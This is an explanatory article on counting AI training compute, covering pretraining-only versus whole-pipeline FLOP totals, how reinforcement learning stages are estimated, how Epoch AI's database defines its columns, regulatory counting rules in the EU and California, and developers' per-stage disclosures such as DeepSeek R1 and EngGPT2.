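# Pretraining-only and whole-pipeline training compute in AI model databases and trend lines

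## What training compute measures and which stages it can include

Training compute is the amount of arithmetic used to train an AI model. Its unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is a single addition or multiplication of two numbers. Epoch AI, a research organization that keeps public databases of AI models, estimates that the Chinese developer DeepSeek used about 3e24 FLOP (a 3 followed by 24 zeros) to pretrain its V3 model, released in December 2024.

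Databases list a training compute total for each model. Researchers use these totals to compare models, and fit long-run trends to them to measure how quickly the field is scaling up. Until late 2024, it hardly mattered which stages a total covered, because nearly all the compute went into pretraining. Some developers have since put a substantial share into a later stage, reinforcement learning (RL), so their models now have two defensible totals, one for pretraining alone and one for all training up to release.

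Counting FLOP requires some conventions. Chips often perform a multiplication and an addition as one fused instruction. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the method page for its model database, counts that instruction as two FLOP to match how chip performance is usually stated. Epoch AI does not adjust for precision, so a 16-bit operation counts the same as a 32-bit one.

### Parameters, tokens and stages

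A language model consists of parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, most of which are in large matrices. It reads and writes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model repeats its arithmetic for every token, and the amount of arithmetic per token grows with the number of parameters.

*Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lists four conventional stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token across a large, general body of text. Midtraining continues this on curated text. Supervised fine-tuning uses demonstrations, which are instructions paired with good answers. The text for these three stages exists before training starts, and the stages differ mainly in which text the developer picks. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model generates the text itself by attempting a task. A grader scores these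 attempts, called rollouts, and training makes the high-scoring ones more probable. Post-training refers to everything after pretraining, including supervised fine-tuning and RL.

### The cost of pretraining

The standard estimate of pretraining compute is 6 × active parameters × tokens. *All the Transformer Math You Need to Know*, a chapter of the online textbook *How To Scale Your Model*, derives it from matrix multiplication. To process a token, the model multiplies a list of numbers representing the token by one matrix of parameters after another. The model uses each parameter in one multiplication and one addition, so running a token through the model, called the forward pass, takes 2 FLOP per parameter.

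Training also requires a backward pass, which goes through the layers in reverse order. For every matrix, the computer calculates how the prediction error would change if the parameters changed and how it would change if the matrix's inputs changed. The optimizer uses the first result to adjust the parameters, and the second is used in the previous layer's calculation. Each result takes a matrix product as large as the one in the forward pass, at 2 FLOP per parameter, so the backward pass takes 4 FLOP per parameter and the whole training step takes 6. Epoch AI points out that the first layer requires only one of the two products because no layer precedes it, but this makes little difference in a network with many layers.

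The rule counts only active parameters because mixture-of-experts models send each token through a few of many parallel blocks. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for each token. With 14.8 trillion training tokens, the rule gives 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion, or about 3.3e24 FLOP. Using all 671 billion parameters would inflate the estimate eighteenfold.

The rule leaves out part of the compute used by attention, the step in which the model compares each token with the others in the text. The omitted compute grows with the length of the text. *How To Scale Your Model* finds that, for a model of typical proportions, it equals the rest of the compute only when the text has eight times as many tokens as there are numbers representing each token, or around 64,000 tokens for a large model. The omission is minor in ordinary pretraining. *Beam Model Technical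 Report* (2026), which uses the 6 × rule, puts it at about 2%.

Pretraining a hypothetical model with 100 billion active parameters on 20 trillion tokens takes 6 × 1e11 × 2e13 = 1.2e25 FLOP.

### The cost of reinforcement learning

*Fast LLM Post-training via Decoupled and Fastest-of-N Speculation* (2025) divides an RL step into three phases. The model generates rollouts for a batch of prompts, graders turn the rollouts into rewards, and a learning phase updates the parameters. The updated model then generates the next batch of rollouts. In GRPO (group relative policy optimization), the method DeepSeek used for its R1 reasoning model, the model answers each question many times and the algorithm compares each answer's reward with its group's average.

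In reinforcement learning, generating a token takes one forward pass, which uses 2 FLOP per parameter. The update takes a forward and a backward pass, which together use 6. *SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning* (2026) therefore counts 8 FLOP per parameter per token. The total includes two forward passes because an inference engine generates the rollout and a separate training engine then processes the same tokens again to compute the update.

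Many RL set-ups also use compute to run a reference model, usually a frozen copy of the model from before RL. They compare the two models' token probabilities to stop the model in training from drifting too far from its starting point. The reference model has the same architecture as the model in training, according to *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (2026), so scoring a rollout with it takes another full forward pass. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) therefore puts RL at 10 FLOP per parameter per token, or 8 without a reference model. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) also gives 10, but raises it to 12 if the software makes a separate pass to compute the probabilities that the model assigned before the update.

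| Work on each rollout token | FLOP per parameter | When it applies |
|---|---|---|
| Generating the rollout | 2 | Always |
| Scoring by a reference model | 2 | When the method penalizes drift |
| Recomputing pre-update probabilities | 2 | When the software uses a separate pass |
| Updating the parameters | 6 | For each token the model trains on |

Grading outputs usually adds little compute. A rule that checks a final answer needs almost no arithmetic, and a reward model makes one forward pass over the finished text. A large model that writes out a verdict uses more compute, and *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* leaves its own judge calls out of the total.

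Adding up the rows assumes that the model trains exactly once on every token it generates, which is often not the case. Developers discard some rollouts and may take several update steps on others, each adding 6 FLOP per parameter per token. *Reuse your FLOPs* (2026) therefore counts the two kinds of token separately, as 2 × parameters × sampled tokens plus 6 × parameters × updated tokens. If the model trains once on every token, generation accounts for a quarter of the compute. But in the baseline run of *Divergent Paths* (2026), which trained an agent with 8 billion parameters, generation took 89% of the compute and training 11%. Those shares imply that the model processed about 24 tokens during generation for every token it trained on.

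A careless estimate applies the pretraining rule to RL unchanged. *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2025), a study of models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, counts 6 × parameters × tokens for each RL step. It adds nothing for generating rollouts or running a reference model, although its training settings include a drift penalty that requires a reference model. Shen and colleagues count 10 FLOP per parameter per token, so this estimate misses 40% of their total. Estimates based on hardware measurements can omit the same terms. *Planner-R1* (2025) calculates its FLOP from a reading supplied by the training software VERL, but VERL takes that reading only during parameter updates, so the total excludes generation and reference scoring. Such an omission does little harm within one study, where it affects every run in much the same way, but it matters when someone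 compares the RL figure with a pretraining figure.

Estimates can also use the same multiplier but rest on different assumptions. In its early-2025 analysis of DeepSeek-R1, Epoch AI used 8 FLOP per active parameter per token, with 4 for the forward pass and 4 for the backward pass. V3's attention mechanism is unusually compute-intensive, which doubles the forward-pass compute at R1's average rollout length of about 4,000 tokens. The calculation also treats the generation pass as the forward pass of the first update. A separate forward pass in the training engine would raise the figure to 10.

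### The two counts

A pretraining-only count includes only the compute used in pretraining. A whole-pipeline count includes both pretraining and post-training compute for the run that produced the released model. The post-training ratio is post-training compute divided by pretraining compute, so a ratio of 100% means both stages used the same amount.

Midtraining falls between pretraining and RL, so a pretraining-only count could include it or leave it out. That choice changes the pretraining-only count and its ratio to the whole-pipeline count, but not the whole-pipeline count itself. Midtraining uses 6 FLOP per parameter per token, as pretraining does, and Song and colleagues put the two in one term when they add up the compute of their own experiments: 6 × parameters × (pretraining + midtraining tokens), plus 8 × parameters × rollout tokens, plus 6 × parameters × any midtraining tokens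 mixed into RL. Their total leaves out some computation, including padding, evaluation, unused rollouts and anything lost to restarts.

Supervised fine-tuning rarely adds much to training compute. Epoch AI estimates that the final fine-tuning set for DeepSeek-R1 had about 6.4 billion tokens. The model trained on it twice, and the total was still less than 0.1% of V3's pretraining tokens. When post-training compute is large relative to pretraining compute, RL is normally the reason.

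Suppose the invented model now goes through RL on 3 trillion rollout tokens, at 8 FLOP per parameter and token. That adds 8 × 1e11 × 3e12 = 2.4e24 FLOP. The pretraining-only count stays at 1.2e25, the whole-pipeline count becomes 1.44e25, and the post-training ratio is 20%. The number of parameters cancels out of the ratio, which leaves (8 × 3) ÷ (6 × 20), so the ratio is proportional to the RL multiplier, here 8. It would be 15% with a multiplier of 6, 25% with 10 and 30% with 12.

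Both counts cover only the final training run and leave out experiments, failed runs and other models used along the way. At the three companies that Denain and Wu (2026) examined in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, this excluded work takes most of the R&D compute budget.

### FLOP and chip-hours

Developers pay for chips by the hour, and the same number of FLOP can take very different amounts of time. Every chip has a peak speed in FLOP per second that real jobs do not reach. Utilization is the share of that peak that a job uses for useful work. *CCL-Bench 1.0* (2026) calculates it by dividing the FLOP that the model's arithmetic requires by the running time, then by the combined peak speed of all the chips. Useful work excludes calculations that the software repeats only to save memory.

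Utilization gives analysts a second way to estimate training compute. EleutherAI, an open research group, relates the two methods in one equation, where the hardware's achieved speed multiplied by training time equals 6 × parameters × tokens. Epoch AI applies the hardware method to ImageGPT, an image model that took roughly 2,500 days of chip time on Nvidia V100s. Each V100 has a peak of 1.25e14 FLOP per second, so at an assumed utilization of 30%, the total is 8.1e21 FLOP. Epoch AI prefers to count operations when it knows enough about the model and data, because the hardware method usually requires guessing the utilization. It gives 30–50% as typical for large training runs, though the Beam developers measured only 18–21% in pretraining.

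RL tends to use less of each chip's arithmetic capacity than pretraining does, mainly because of generation. A model writes a rollout one token at a time, and at every step the chip has to fetch the parameters and stored context from memory to do a small amount of arithmetic. Memory bandwidth therefore limits the speed, and much of the arithmetic hardware sits idle. *Think Before You Grid-Search* (2026) works out a case in which a chip handling 64 requests at once runs at 80% of its memory bandwidth but reaches only 12% compute utilization. Pretraining avoids most of this idle time because the text already exists, so the chip can process many tokens in parallel.

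If the invented model has a utilization of 35% in pretraining and 10% in RL, on chips with a peak of 9.89e14 FLOP per second (the figure Denain and Wu use for Nvidia's H800), pretraining takes about 9.6 million chip-hours and RL about 6.7 million. RL then uses 70% as many chip-hours as pretraining, but only 20% as many FLOP. The 70% doesn't depend on the chip's peak speed, because it is the FLOP ratio multiplied by the ratio of the two utilization rates (20% × 35 ÷ 10 = 70%).

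The conversion can also go wrong in the other direction. Someone who knew only that RL took 70% as many chip-hours as pretraining, and assumed equal utilization, would estimate that the RL stage used 8.4e24 FLOP instead of the correct 2.4e24.

Analysts disagree on how low utilization falls in RL. Denain and Wu assume 5–20% in their main text and 1–10% in their appendix, while Epoch AI's DeepSeek-R1 analysis from the previous year dismissed a rate of around 5% as unrealistically low. If pretraining utilization stays at 35%, RL rates between 1% and 20% would put the hypothetical model's ratio of RL to pretraining chip-hours between 35% and 700%. Readers therefore need to know whether a developer's reported RL share of training compute refers to FLOP or chip time to interpret it.

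### What the difference looks like on a chart

Charts of training compute normally use a logarithmic axis, on which every tenfold increase, or order of magnitude, takes up the same height. Switching a model from the pretraining-only to the whole-pipeline count multiplies its value by 1 plus the post-training ratio, so its point rises by the base-10 logarithm of that factor. On a chart 20 centimeters tall that spans ten orders of magnitude, a ratio of 1% raises the point by 0.004 of an order of magnitude, or less than a tenth of a millimeter, which is too small to see. The invented model's ratio of 20% raises it by 0.08, or about a millimeter and a half. A ratio of 100% doubles the value and raises the point by 0.3, or 6 millimeters.

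A shift of 0.3 orders of magnitude is smaller than the uncertainty in many of the figures. Epoch AI gives even its "Confident" entries a 90% range of a factor of three either way, about 0.5 orders of magnitude, and its "Speculative" entries a factor of 31. But estimation errors can be too high or too low, so they partly cancel across many models. Leaving out post-training can only lower an estimate, and it does so most for the models with the most RL.

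## What the databases say they record

Epoch AI's database of AI models goes back to 1950 and held 3,731 models in late November 2026. Its main page, *AI Models*, describes it as the largest public database of its kind. Anyone can download the data, so the meaning of the training compute column matters to many people outside Epoch AI. Two pages of the documentation define that column slightly differently.

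### Two definitions of one column

On its Records page, Epoch AI defines training compute as the total for a given model, "i.e. pretrain + finetune". This covers the whole pipeline if "finetune" includes every stage after pretraining. Epoch AI already used the phrase in its *Epoch Database Guide*, last edited in February 2024, before RL used much compute.

On its *Estimation* page, Epoch AI also calls the figure a total and says it includes the compute for any pretrained base model used as a component. In the next sentence, it assigns fine-tuning compute to a separate column but does not say whether the total still includes it. The fine-tuning column could repeat part of the total or hold compute that the total leaves out.

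The difference matters most for reasoning models, which developers usually make by applying RL to a base model that they have already pretrained. The invented model from the previous section used 1.2e25 FLOP in pretraining and 2.4e24 in RL. Its entry would depend on which reading is right:

| Reading | Training compute column | Fine-tuning column | The two columns added |
|---|---|---|---|
| The total includes fine-tuning | 1.44e25 | 2.4e24 | 1.68e25, with RL counted twice |
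| The total leaves fine-tuning out | 1.2e25 | 2.4e24 | 1.44e25, the correct whole-pipeline count |

Adding the columns overstates the model's compute by 2.4e24 FLOP (17%) if the first reading is right, and not adding them understates it by the same amount if the second is right.

Calculating compute from the training time column can also miss part of the total. According to Epoch AI, the column covers every phase, including pretraining, supervised fine-tuning and RL, but leaves out time spent on a base model that the developer had already published. If the invented model's base came out first, multiplying the training time by the number of chips and their achieved speed would give 2.4e24 FLOP, while the training compute column would also include the base.

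The first reading is more likely. In a footnote to *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies*, Epoch AI describes its estimates as an unweighted sum of pretraining and post-training compute. The sum excludes other uses of compute, such as generating synthetic data (training text written by a model). Epoch AI's article on GPT-5, *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5*, adds that "training compute" refers to the final training run and not to experiments. Epoch AI's stated policy is therefore to count the whole pipeline, but individual entries can follow it only where someone knows, or is willing to estimate, how much compute the later stages used.

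The policy also depends on what counts as fine-tuning. Epoch AI treats a stage as fine-tuning if the developer calls it that, or if it is clearly a distinct phase that starts from a pretrained model. RL meets the second criterion. Midtraining is harder to classify because one developer may present it as the end of pretraining and another as a separate phase, so the same work could lead to different figures in the fine-tuning column.

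The instructions for filling in the total also date from before large-scale RL. Epoch AI tells its staff to calculate the total from GPU-hours or from "backpropagation gradient updates", the steps that change a model's parameters. Those steps don't include generating rollouts, so a total that counted only them would include the invented model's RL stage but put it at 1.8e24 FLOP instead of 2.4e24.

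### The Llama 2-70B entry

Epoch AI illustrates the columns with Meta's Llama 2-70B, released in July 2023, which it describes as one of the best-documented recent models. The entry's notes contain two calculations of training compute.

The first calculation starts from hardware. Meta reported 3.3 million GPU-hours of pretraining on Nvidia A100 chips for all the Llama 2 models, including 1,720,320 for the model with 70 billion parameters. At a peak of about 3.12e14 FLOP per second and 40% utilization, the 70-billion-parameter model's hours come to 7.7e23 FLOP. The second calculation applies the pretraining rule to the model's 2 trillion training tokens, and 6 × 70 billion × 2 trillion gives 8.4e23 FLOP. The recorded total, 8.1e23, is about midway between the two results.

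Both calculations cover only pretraining, and the example for the fine-tuning column is blank. The entry may still be complete, because its name suggests the base model and not Llama 2-Chat, the fine-tuned version that Meta released alongside it. But the abstract stored with the entry describes both models, and a user can't tell from the number which one it covers.

Other columns in the entry have the same limit. The example lists 1,000 chips and a training time of 1,728 hours, or 1.728 million chip-hours. That is within half a percent of the GPU-hours Meta reported for pretraining, so the training time also appears to exclude later phases, although the column's definition includes them. The recorded utilization, 41.92%, equals 8.1e23 FLOP divided by the chips' peak output over the GPU-hours Meta reported. Epoch AI evidently derived the utilization from the compute estimate, so it can't be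 used to check that estimate.

For a model from 2023, a pretraining-only figure is close to the total. In *Three issues*, Epoch AI estimates that pretraining made up 90–99% of total training compute when the EU drafted its AI Act, so post-training compute was about 1% to 11% of pretraining compute. For a model with a large RL stage, the same two calculations would miss much more of the total. They would put a pretraining-only figure in a column defined as total training compute, and a user would have to read the notes to find out.

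### How much of the database has values

In late November 2026, Epoch AI had training compute figures for 1,429 of the 3,731 models, or 38%. It had fine-tuning figures for 260, or 7%. At least 1,169 models with a training compute figure therefore had no fine-tuning figure.

A blank entry for fine-tuning compute may mean that the model had no fine-tuning, as was the case for many older models. It may also mean that the developer fine-tuned the model without disclosing the compute, or that Epoch AI included that compute in the total without recording it separately.

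The first explanation doesn't work for some models. Epoch AI names a base model only for models fine-tuned from another model, and it does so for 709 entries. Only 260 entries in the database list fine-tuning compute, so at least 449 of those 709 (63%) lack it. For these models, users cannot separate the two stages using the columns.

The free-text notes, which Epoch AI has for 1,690 models, are more informative. They can show which GPU-hours or tokens went into an estimate, as they do for Llama 2-70B. A researcher who wants a consistent count has to read the notes entry by entry, which is feasible for a few dozen leading models, where the choice of count also matters most.

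### Post-training columns in the exported data

Epoch AI's downloadable files contain columns that the Records page doesn't describe. DataHub's *Epoch Data on AI Models*, a republished copy last updated in March 2026, lists the columns in each of the four files. One file covers all models, and the others cover notable models (which meet criteria such as heavy use or many citations), large-scale models (above 1e23 FLOP) and frontier models.

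| Column | All models | Notable | Large-scale | Frontier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Fine-tuning compute | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Post-training compute | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Base model compute | No | No | No | Yes |
| Total compute - (base + finetune) | No | No | No | Yes |
| Distillation or synthetic data compute | No | No | No | Yes |

Much trend research studies notable models, but the file for those models has no post-training column. Researchers who need that column have to merge it in from another file.

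The new columns don't make clear how Epoch AI defines its total. The column descriptions are DataHub's own, and they say post-training compute covers "RLHF, fine-tuning, etc." (RLHF is reinforcement learning (RL) from human feedback, with rewards based on people's preferences). This definition overlaps with the fine-tuning column. The same compute could be recorded in both columns, or a model's RL could be recorded in one and its supervised fine-tuning in the other.

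The meaning of the combined column, "Total compute - (base + finetune)", is also unclear. DataHub interprets it as the sum of base model and fine-tuning compute, but if the hyphen is a minus sign, the column is the total minus those two parts. Under DataHub's interpretation, the column is weak evidence against the stated policy, because Epoch AI would have little need for it if the ordinary total always included both parts. But the column may be left over from an old calculation, since the frontier file also contains what look like internal working columns, such as the name of the person who created each record.

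According to the *Epoch Database Guide*, Epoch AI added the fine-tuning column, along with links from fine-tuned models to their base models, in November 2023. The date of the post-training compute column is less certain. The guide's list of columns, last edited three months later, does not include it, and Epoch AI's later changelog entries, for June 2024, May 2025 and July 2025, do not mention it. The column was in DataHub's copy by 19 March 2026, so Epoch AI probably added it in the previous two years, during which RL became a major use of compute.

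No published count shows how many entries have a value in the post-training column. Epoch AI's coverage figures omit the column, and DataHub gives no figure for it. DataHub's row counts are also unreliable. It puts the file of all models at about 21,000 entries, while *CPSC 573 Data Cleaning Report*, a student project on the same data, found about 3,237. DataHub may have counted lines instead of entries, since notes in the file run over several lines.

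Epoch AI assumes a lower utilization for RL than for the other stages when it converts the database's FLOP into dollars, so it first needs each total split by stage.

### Confidence grades

Epoch AI gives nearly every entry a confidence grade. According to its changelog, each grade has stood for a 90% confidence interval since June 2024. The earlier guide defined the grades in words. "Likely", for example, meant that staff had made some assumptions but had most of the key information. The last column of the table below shows how large an omitted post-training stage would have to be, relative to pretraining, to move the true value to the top of the interval.

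| Grade | Interval | Interval for a recorded 1e25 FLOP | Omitted post-training ratio that reaches the top |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confident | Factor of 3 either way | 3.3e24 to 3e25 | 200% |
| Likely | Factor of 10 either way | 1e24 to 1e26 | 900% |
| Speculative | Factor of 31 either way | 3.2e23 to 3.1e26 | 3,000% |

Epoch AI assigns the grades according to the inputs to a calculation, not which training stages it covers. The grades therefore don't allow for the choice between counting pretraining alone and counting the whole pipeline, even though a post-training ratio of 100% stays inside the narrowest interval.

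Epoch AI explains the grades with examples. An entry is Confident if the developer reported compute, model size and dataset size directly, or if the only guessed value is hardware utilization and it falls within the usual range. MedBERT, a medical language model trained for a week on one V100 chip, is graded Likely because its developers did not report the numerical precision, which could change the compute estimate fourfold. GPT-4 is Speculative because Epoch AI had to rely on secondhand reports about its hardware and training time.

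Under these rules, a model could be graded Confident if its developer published exact parameter and token counts for pretraining but nothing about RL. That grade would be correct for pretraining compute alone, but too generous for the whole-pipeline compute that the column is supposed to contain.

Each grade also covers training compute, parameters and dataset size together, and describes the least certain of those that have an entry. Epoch AI notes that this is typically compute, but a Speculative grade alone doesn't establish that compute is the least certain value. The exported data has columns for lower and upper bounds on training compute, which would be more precise than a grade where Epoch AI has filled them in.

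### The frontier flag

Epoch AI flags a model as frontier if it ranked near the top by training compute when it was released. *AI Models* gave the cut-off as the top 10 in July 2026, but Epoch AI's Records page still gave it as the top 5 in late November.

Earlier versions of Epoch AI's site suggest that the cut-off changed and that one page kept the old text. In April 2025, *Large-scale AI models* used a top-5 cut-off. On 2 May, Epoch AI wrote in its changelog that it had "clarified" the criterion, but did not say how. By September, *Data on AI Models* used a top-10 cut-off.

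The current rule is almost certainly the top 10, since the number of models flagged as frontier barely changed as the database grew. The *CPSC 573 Data Cleaning Report* found about 137 frontier models when the database held 3,237 models, and Epoch AI counted 138 when it held 3,731. A return to the top 5 would probably have shortened the list considerably.

With either cut-off, whether a model is flagged depends on which training compute is counted. Suppose the tenth-largest model at some date used 1.3e25 FLOP, nearly all of it in pretraining. The invented model would make the list if its whole pipeline were counted (1.44e25 FLOP), but not if only its pretraining were (1.2e25 FLOP). If some entries include RL and others don't, the ranking mixes two measures. Epoch AI also can't rank a model that has no compute estimate, so a developer that discloses too little may have no flagged model, however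 much compute it used.

The flag can affect a trend line by changing both which models enter the analysis and how high each one is plotted.

### What happens to the label when others reuse the data

Our World in Data, which publishes charts of long-run trends, used the database for its article *The brief history of artificial intelligence*, according to the *Epoch Database Guide*. The Stanford AI Index, an annual report on the state of the field, cites Epoch AI's research, according to Epoch AI. If a chart copies only the label "training compute", its readers can't see the notes, the grade or the fine-tuning column, and the label could mean compute for pretraining alone or for the whole pipeline.

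Some people who reuse the data add their own definitions. *Data Dictionary*, the documentation of a small project that downloaded the notable models data in May 2026, lists the column as "total training FLOP" but later on the same page defines training compute as the operations performed during pretraining. The second definition contradicts Epoch AI's, although it would be accurate for an entry like Llama 2-70B.

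DataHub's description also changes the meaning of the frontier flag. It says the frontier file contains the most capable models at each point in time, but Epoch AI assigns the flag by training compute, regardless of capability. A model with the best test scores of its day would not qualify if it was trained with modest compute.

### Counting rules written for regulation

Regulators and AI companies also need to define training compute, because under some laws it determines which models get extra scrutiny. The European Commission (2025) included a counting rule in an annex to its *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models*, published in July 2025. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, also has one; the policy archive AGORA reproduces the law as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body set up by large AI developers,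 published recommendations for measuring training compute in its *Issue Brief*.

| Rule | Fine-tuning and RL | Generating synthetic data | Discarded work | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Included, by stated policy | Left out | Experiments left out | Graded, from a factor of 3 to 31 |
| European Commission | Included | Included unless the data is public | Discarded samples included, failed experiments left out | Within 30% |
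| SB 53 | Included by name | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not specified |
| Frontier Model Forum | Not listed by stage | Not mentioned | Discarded branches left out | Approximations under 5% allowed |

The European Commission has the broadest rule, asking developers to count all compute that contributes to a model's capabilities. The AI Act places extra duties on models whose cumulative training compute passes 1e25 FLOP, and its recitals extend "cumulative" to activities meant to improve a model's capabilities before deployment, including fine-tuning and synthetic data generation. The Commission decided against a full list of such activities because there are many and they change quickly.

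Its exclusions mostly follow from the same principle. Developers can leave out safety tests and other evaluations, which measure a model without improving it, research whose only product is what the staff learned, and calculations that the software repeats to save memory. They can also leave out the training of reward models and of the larger "parent" models whose outputs a smaller model learns to imitate. This exclusion fits the principle less well, because both kinds of model improve the final one.

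The Commission is clearer than Epoch AI about which compute to count for a reasoning model built on an earlier base model. A developer that starts from existing parameters has to include the compute used to train them and any compute that directly contributes to further updates.

It is less clear whether rollouts count, because the annex doesn't discuss them. It does require developers to count the compute used to generate private synthetic data, including discarded samples. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, all 100 count. Rollouts fit that description, since the model generates them and then trains on them. For models below the higher-risk class, however, the Commission counts only compute "directly contributing to parameter updates", which a developer might take to exclude generation. In the agent training run from *Divergent Paths*, where generation took 89%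 of the compute, that reading would exclude most of the RL stage's compute.

Synthetic data can make the Commission's total much larger than Epoch AI's. For phi-4, a Microsoft model trained on an unusually large share of synthetic text, Epoch AI estimates the compute for generating that text at about 25% of the pretraining budget. Epoch AI leaves this compute out of its total, but the Commission's rule would include it unless the text was public. The Commission makes this exception because developers may not be able to tell public synthetic text from other public text.

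The Commission accepts any method that is, in the developer's best judgment, accurate to within 30% of the reported figure. This is much stricter than Epoch AI's narrowest grade, but a developer has access to its own records. If a developer wrongly left out an RL stage that used 20% as much compute as pretraining and made no other error, its figure would still fall within the margin. The developer wouldn't learn of the mistake from the Commission's worked examples, in which the Commission estimates the compute of eight small models from total GPU-hours or from 6 × parameters × tokens, as in the Llama 2-70B entry, with no separate term for a later stage.

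The Frontier Model Forum also treats compute as a stand-in for capability, and uses this to justify its exclusions. It excludes repeated calculations because they save memory without making the model better, and discarded branches because they contribute nothing explicit to the final model. The brief refers to "total training compute" but doesn't list the stages this includes. It mentions post-training only in a recommendation about reporting. Developers often make many post-trained versions of one pretrained model. If several exceed a threshold, the Forum recommends reporting only the best one in a given period, such as six months, because assessing every version would be expensive.

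The Forum allows approximations that together change the total by less than 5%. By that standard, a developer could leave out DeepSeek-R1's supervised fine-tuning, which Epoch AI estimates used less than 0.1% as many tokens as V3's pretraining, but not the invented model's RL stage, which makes up a sixth of the whole-pipeline count.

California's rule, SB 53, is the shortest and the most explicit about RL. It applies to models trained with more than 1e26 operations, counting the original training run and "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications". It therefore covers a model with 9e25 FLOP of pretraining and 2e25 of RL, even though the pretraining alone is below the threshold. In the act's findings, the Legislature states a general aim of tracking the most advanced systems without burdening smaller companies behind the frontier. It gives no specific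 reason for including the later stages, but a threshold on pretraining alone would let a developer stay below it by moving compute into RL.

By 1 January 2027, and every year after, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definition. It must consider whether developers can tell before training that the law will apply to them, how complex that determination is, and whether outsiders can verify it. Outsiders will find it hard to verify a compute count that includes RL unless developers publish how much compute that stage used.

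## What developers disclose about compute by stage

An outsider can calculate a post-training ratio only if the developer publishes separate figures for pretraining and later training. Few developers publish both, and most of those few make or build on open models, whose parameters anyone can download. They usually report chip-hours, so converting their ratios into FLOP requires an assumption about utilization.

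### DeepSeek-V3 and R1

The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (December 2024) lists 2,664,000 hours on H800 chips for pretraining and 5,000 for post-training, or 0.2% as much. Between the two, DeepSeek spent 119,000 hours extending the length of text the model can handle. Counting that step as post-training would raise the ratio to 4.7%, so its classification affects the ratio far more than all the fine-tuning and RL that followed.

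DeepSeek made R1, released in January 2025, by further training V3's base model. It gave no compute figure for R1 at first, so Epoch AI estimated the main RL phase from the parts of the training loop:

| Input | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Update steps | 8,000 | Figures in DeepSeek's paper |
| Questions per step | 1,024 | Assumed from DeepSeek's earlier work |
| Answers per question | 64 | Assumed from DeepSeek's earlier work |
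| Average answer length | 4,000 tokens | A figure in DeepSeek's paper |
| FLOP per active parameter per token | 8 | V3's architecture |

Multiplying the first four inputs gives about 2 trillion rollout tokens. With 37 billion active parameters, that is about 6e23 FLOP, roughly 20% of V3's pretraining compute. Epoch AI called the two assumed inputs its biggest source of uncertainty.

Epoch AI estimated that the RL phase would have cost about $1 million at 23% utilization, the figure it had worked out for V3's pretraining. It compared this estimate with DeepSeek's prices for customers. At the discounted rate of $0.30 per million tokens, generating 2 trillion tokens would cost $600,000, which seemed consistent with the estimate once the cost of updating the model was added. But both calculations used the same token count, so the comparison couldn't reveal an error in that count.

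DeepSeek later disclosed the cost in material accompanying the peer-reviewed version of its paper in *Nature*. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* reported it as $294,000, on top of about $6 million for the base model. A secondary summary, *DeepSeek R1*, lists the H800-hours behind the $294,000: 101,000 for R1-Zero, 5,000 for creating fine-tuning data and 41,000 for R1 itself. R1-Zero is the model produced by the RL phase that Epoch AI had estimated.

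The estimate of 6e23 FLOP for R1-Zero was too high. At 23% utilization, that much compute would take about 490,000 chip-hours, nearly five times the published 101,000. To do it in 101,000 chip-hours, each chip would have had to run faster than the peak speed Epoch AI assumed. The error is most likely in the number of rollouts per step, which Epoch AI had put at 65,536 (1,024 × 64). About 13,500 rollouts per step would match the published hours at 23% utilization, and about 2,900 would match them at 5%.

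In chip-hours, the ratio for R1 is 5.5% if all 147,000 hours count. Including them all is debatable because R1-Zero is a separate model. DeepSeek used some of its outputs as training data for R1, but started R1's training from V3's base model. A strict count of the final training run would include only the 41,000 hours for R1, which gives a ratio of 1.5%. R1's own RL phase took less than half as many hours as R1-Zero's, although Epoch AI had guessed that it might take as much compute.

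The 20% figure can still affect estimates for other models, despite the disclosure. In a later analysis of how far reasoning training could scale, Epoch AI suggested R1's 6e23 FLOP as a possible baseline for OpenAI's o1, a closed model with similar test scores. Any estimate that starts from that baseline contains the same error.

### Small post-training stages

Some reasoning models used even less RL compute relative to their base model. Nvidia made Llama-Nemotron Ultra from Meta's Llama 3.1 405B and reported 140,000 H100-hours for the RL stage. Epoch AI assumed 30% utilization of the chip's 16-bit peak, which gives 1.5e23 FLOP, or about 0.4% of the 4e25 FLOP used to train the base model. Nvidia generated the rollouts in 8-bit precision, at which the chip is twice as fast, but doubling the estimate would still leave the ratio below 1%. Without that doubling, 10% utilization would give 0.13%.

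Epoch AI estimated the RL compute for Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning from its number of rollouts. The model trained for 90 RL steps, each with 64 problems and 8 attempts per problem. Epoch AI read an average length of about 10,000 tokens per attempt off a graph, which gives a total of about 460 million tokens. At 6 FLOP per parameter per token, a model with 14 billion parameters would need about 4e19 FLOP, less than 0.01% of its pretraining compute. The 6 FLOP figure excludes the compute used to generate the attempts, but including it would raise the figure to 8 and the total by only a third.

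Both figures cover only RL. Nvidia and Microsoft had already fine-tuned the models on worked solutions, many of them generated by other reasoning models, and including the compute for that fine-tuning would raise the ratios.

A 2026 model from the Italian company Engineering Group has a more complete record, because its developers trained it from scratch and reported every stage. Ciarfaglia, Cipolla and colleagues (2026), in *EngGPT2*, list these hours on A100 chips:

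| Stage | A100-hours | Utilization | FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 235,000 | 21% | 5.5e22 |
| Long-context training | 2,000 | 14% | 3.1e20 |
| Midtraining | 12,000 | 8% | 1.1e21 |
| Post-training | 4,000 | Varies, below 10% | 3.6e20 |

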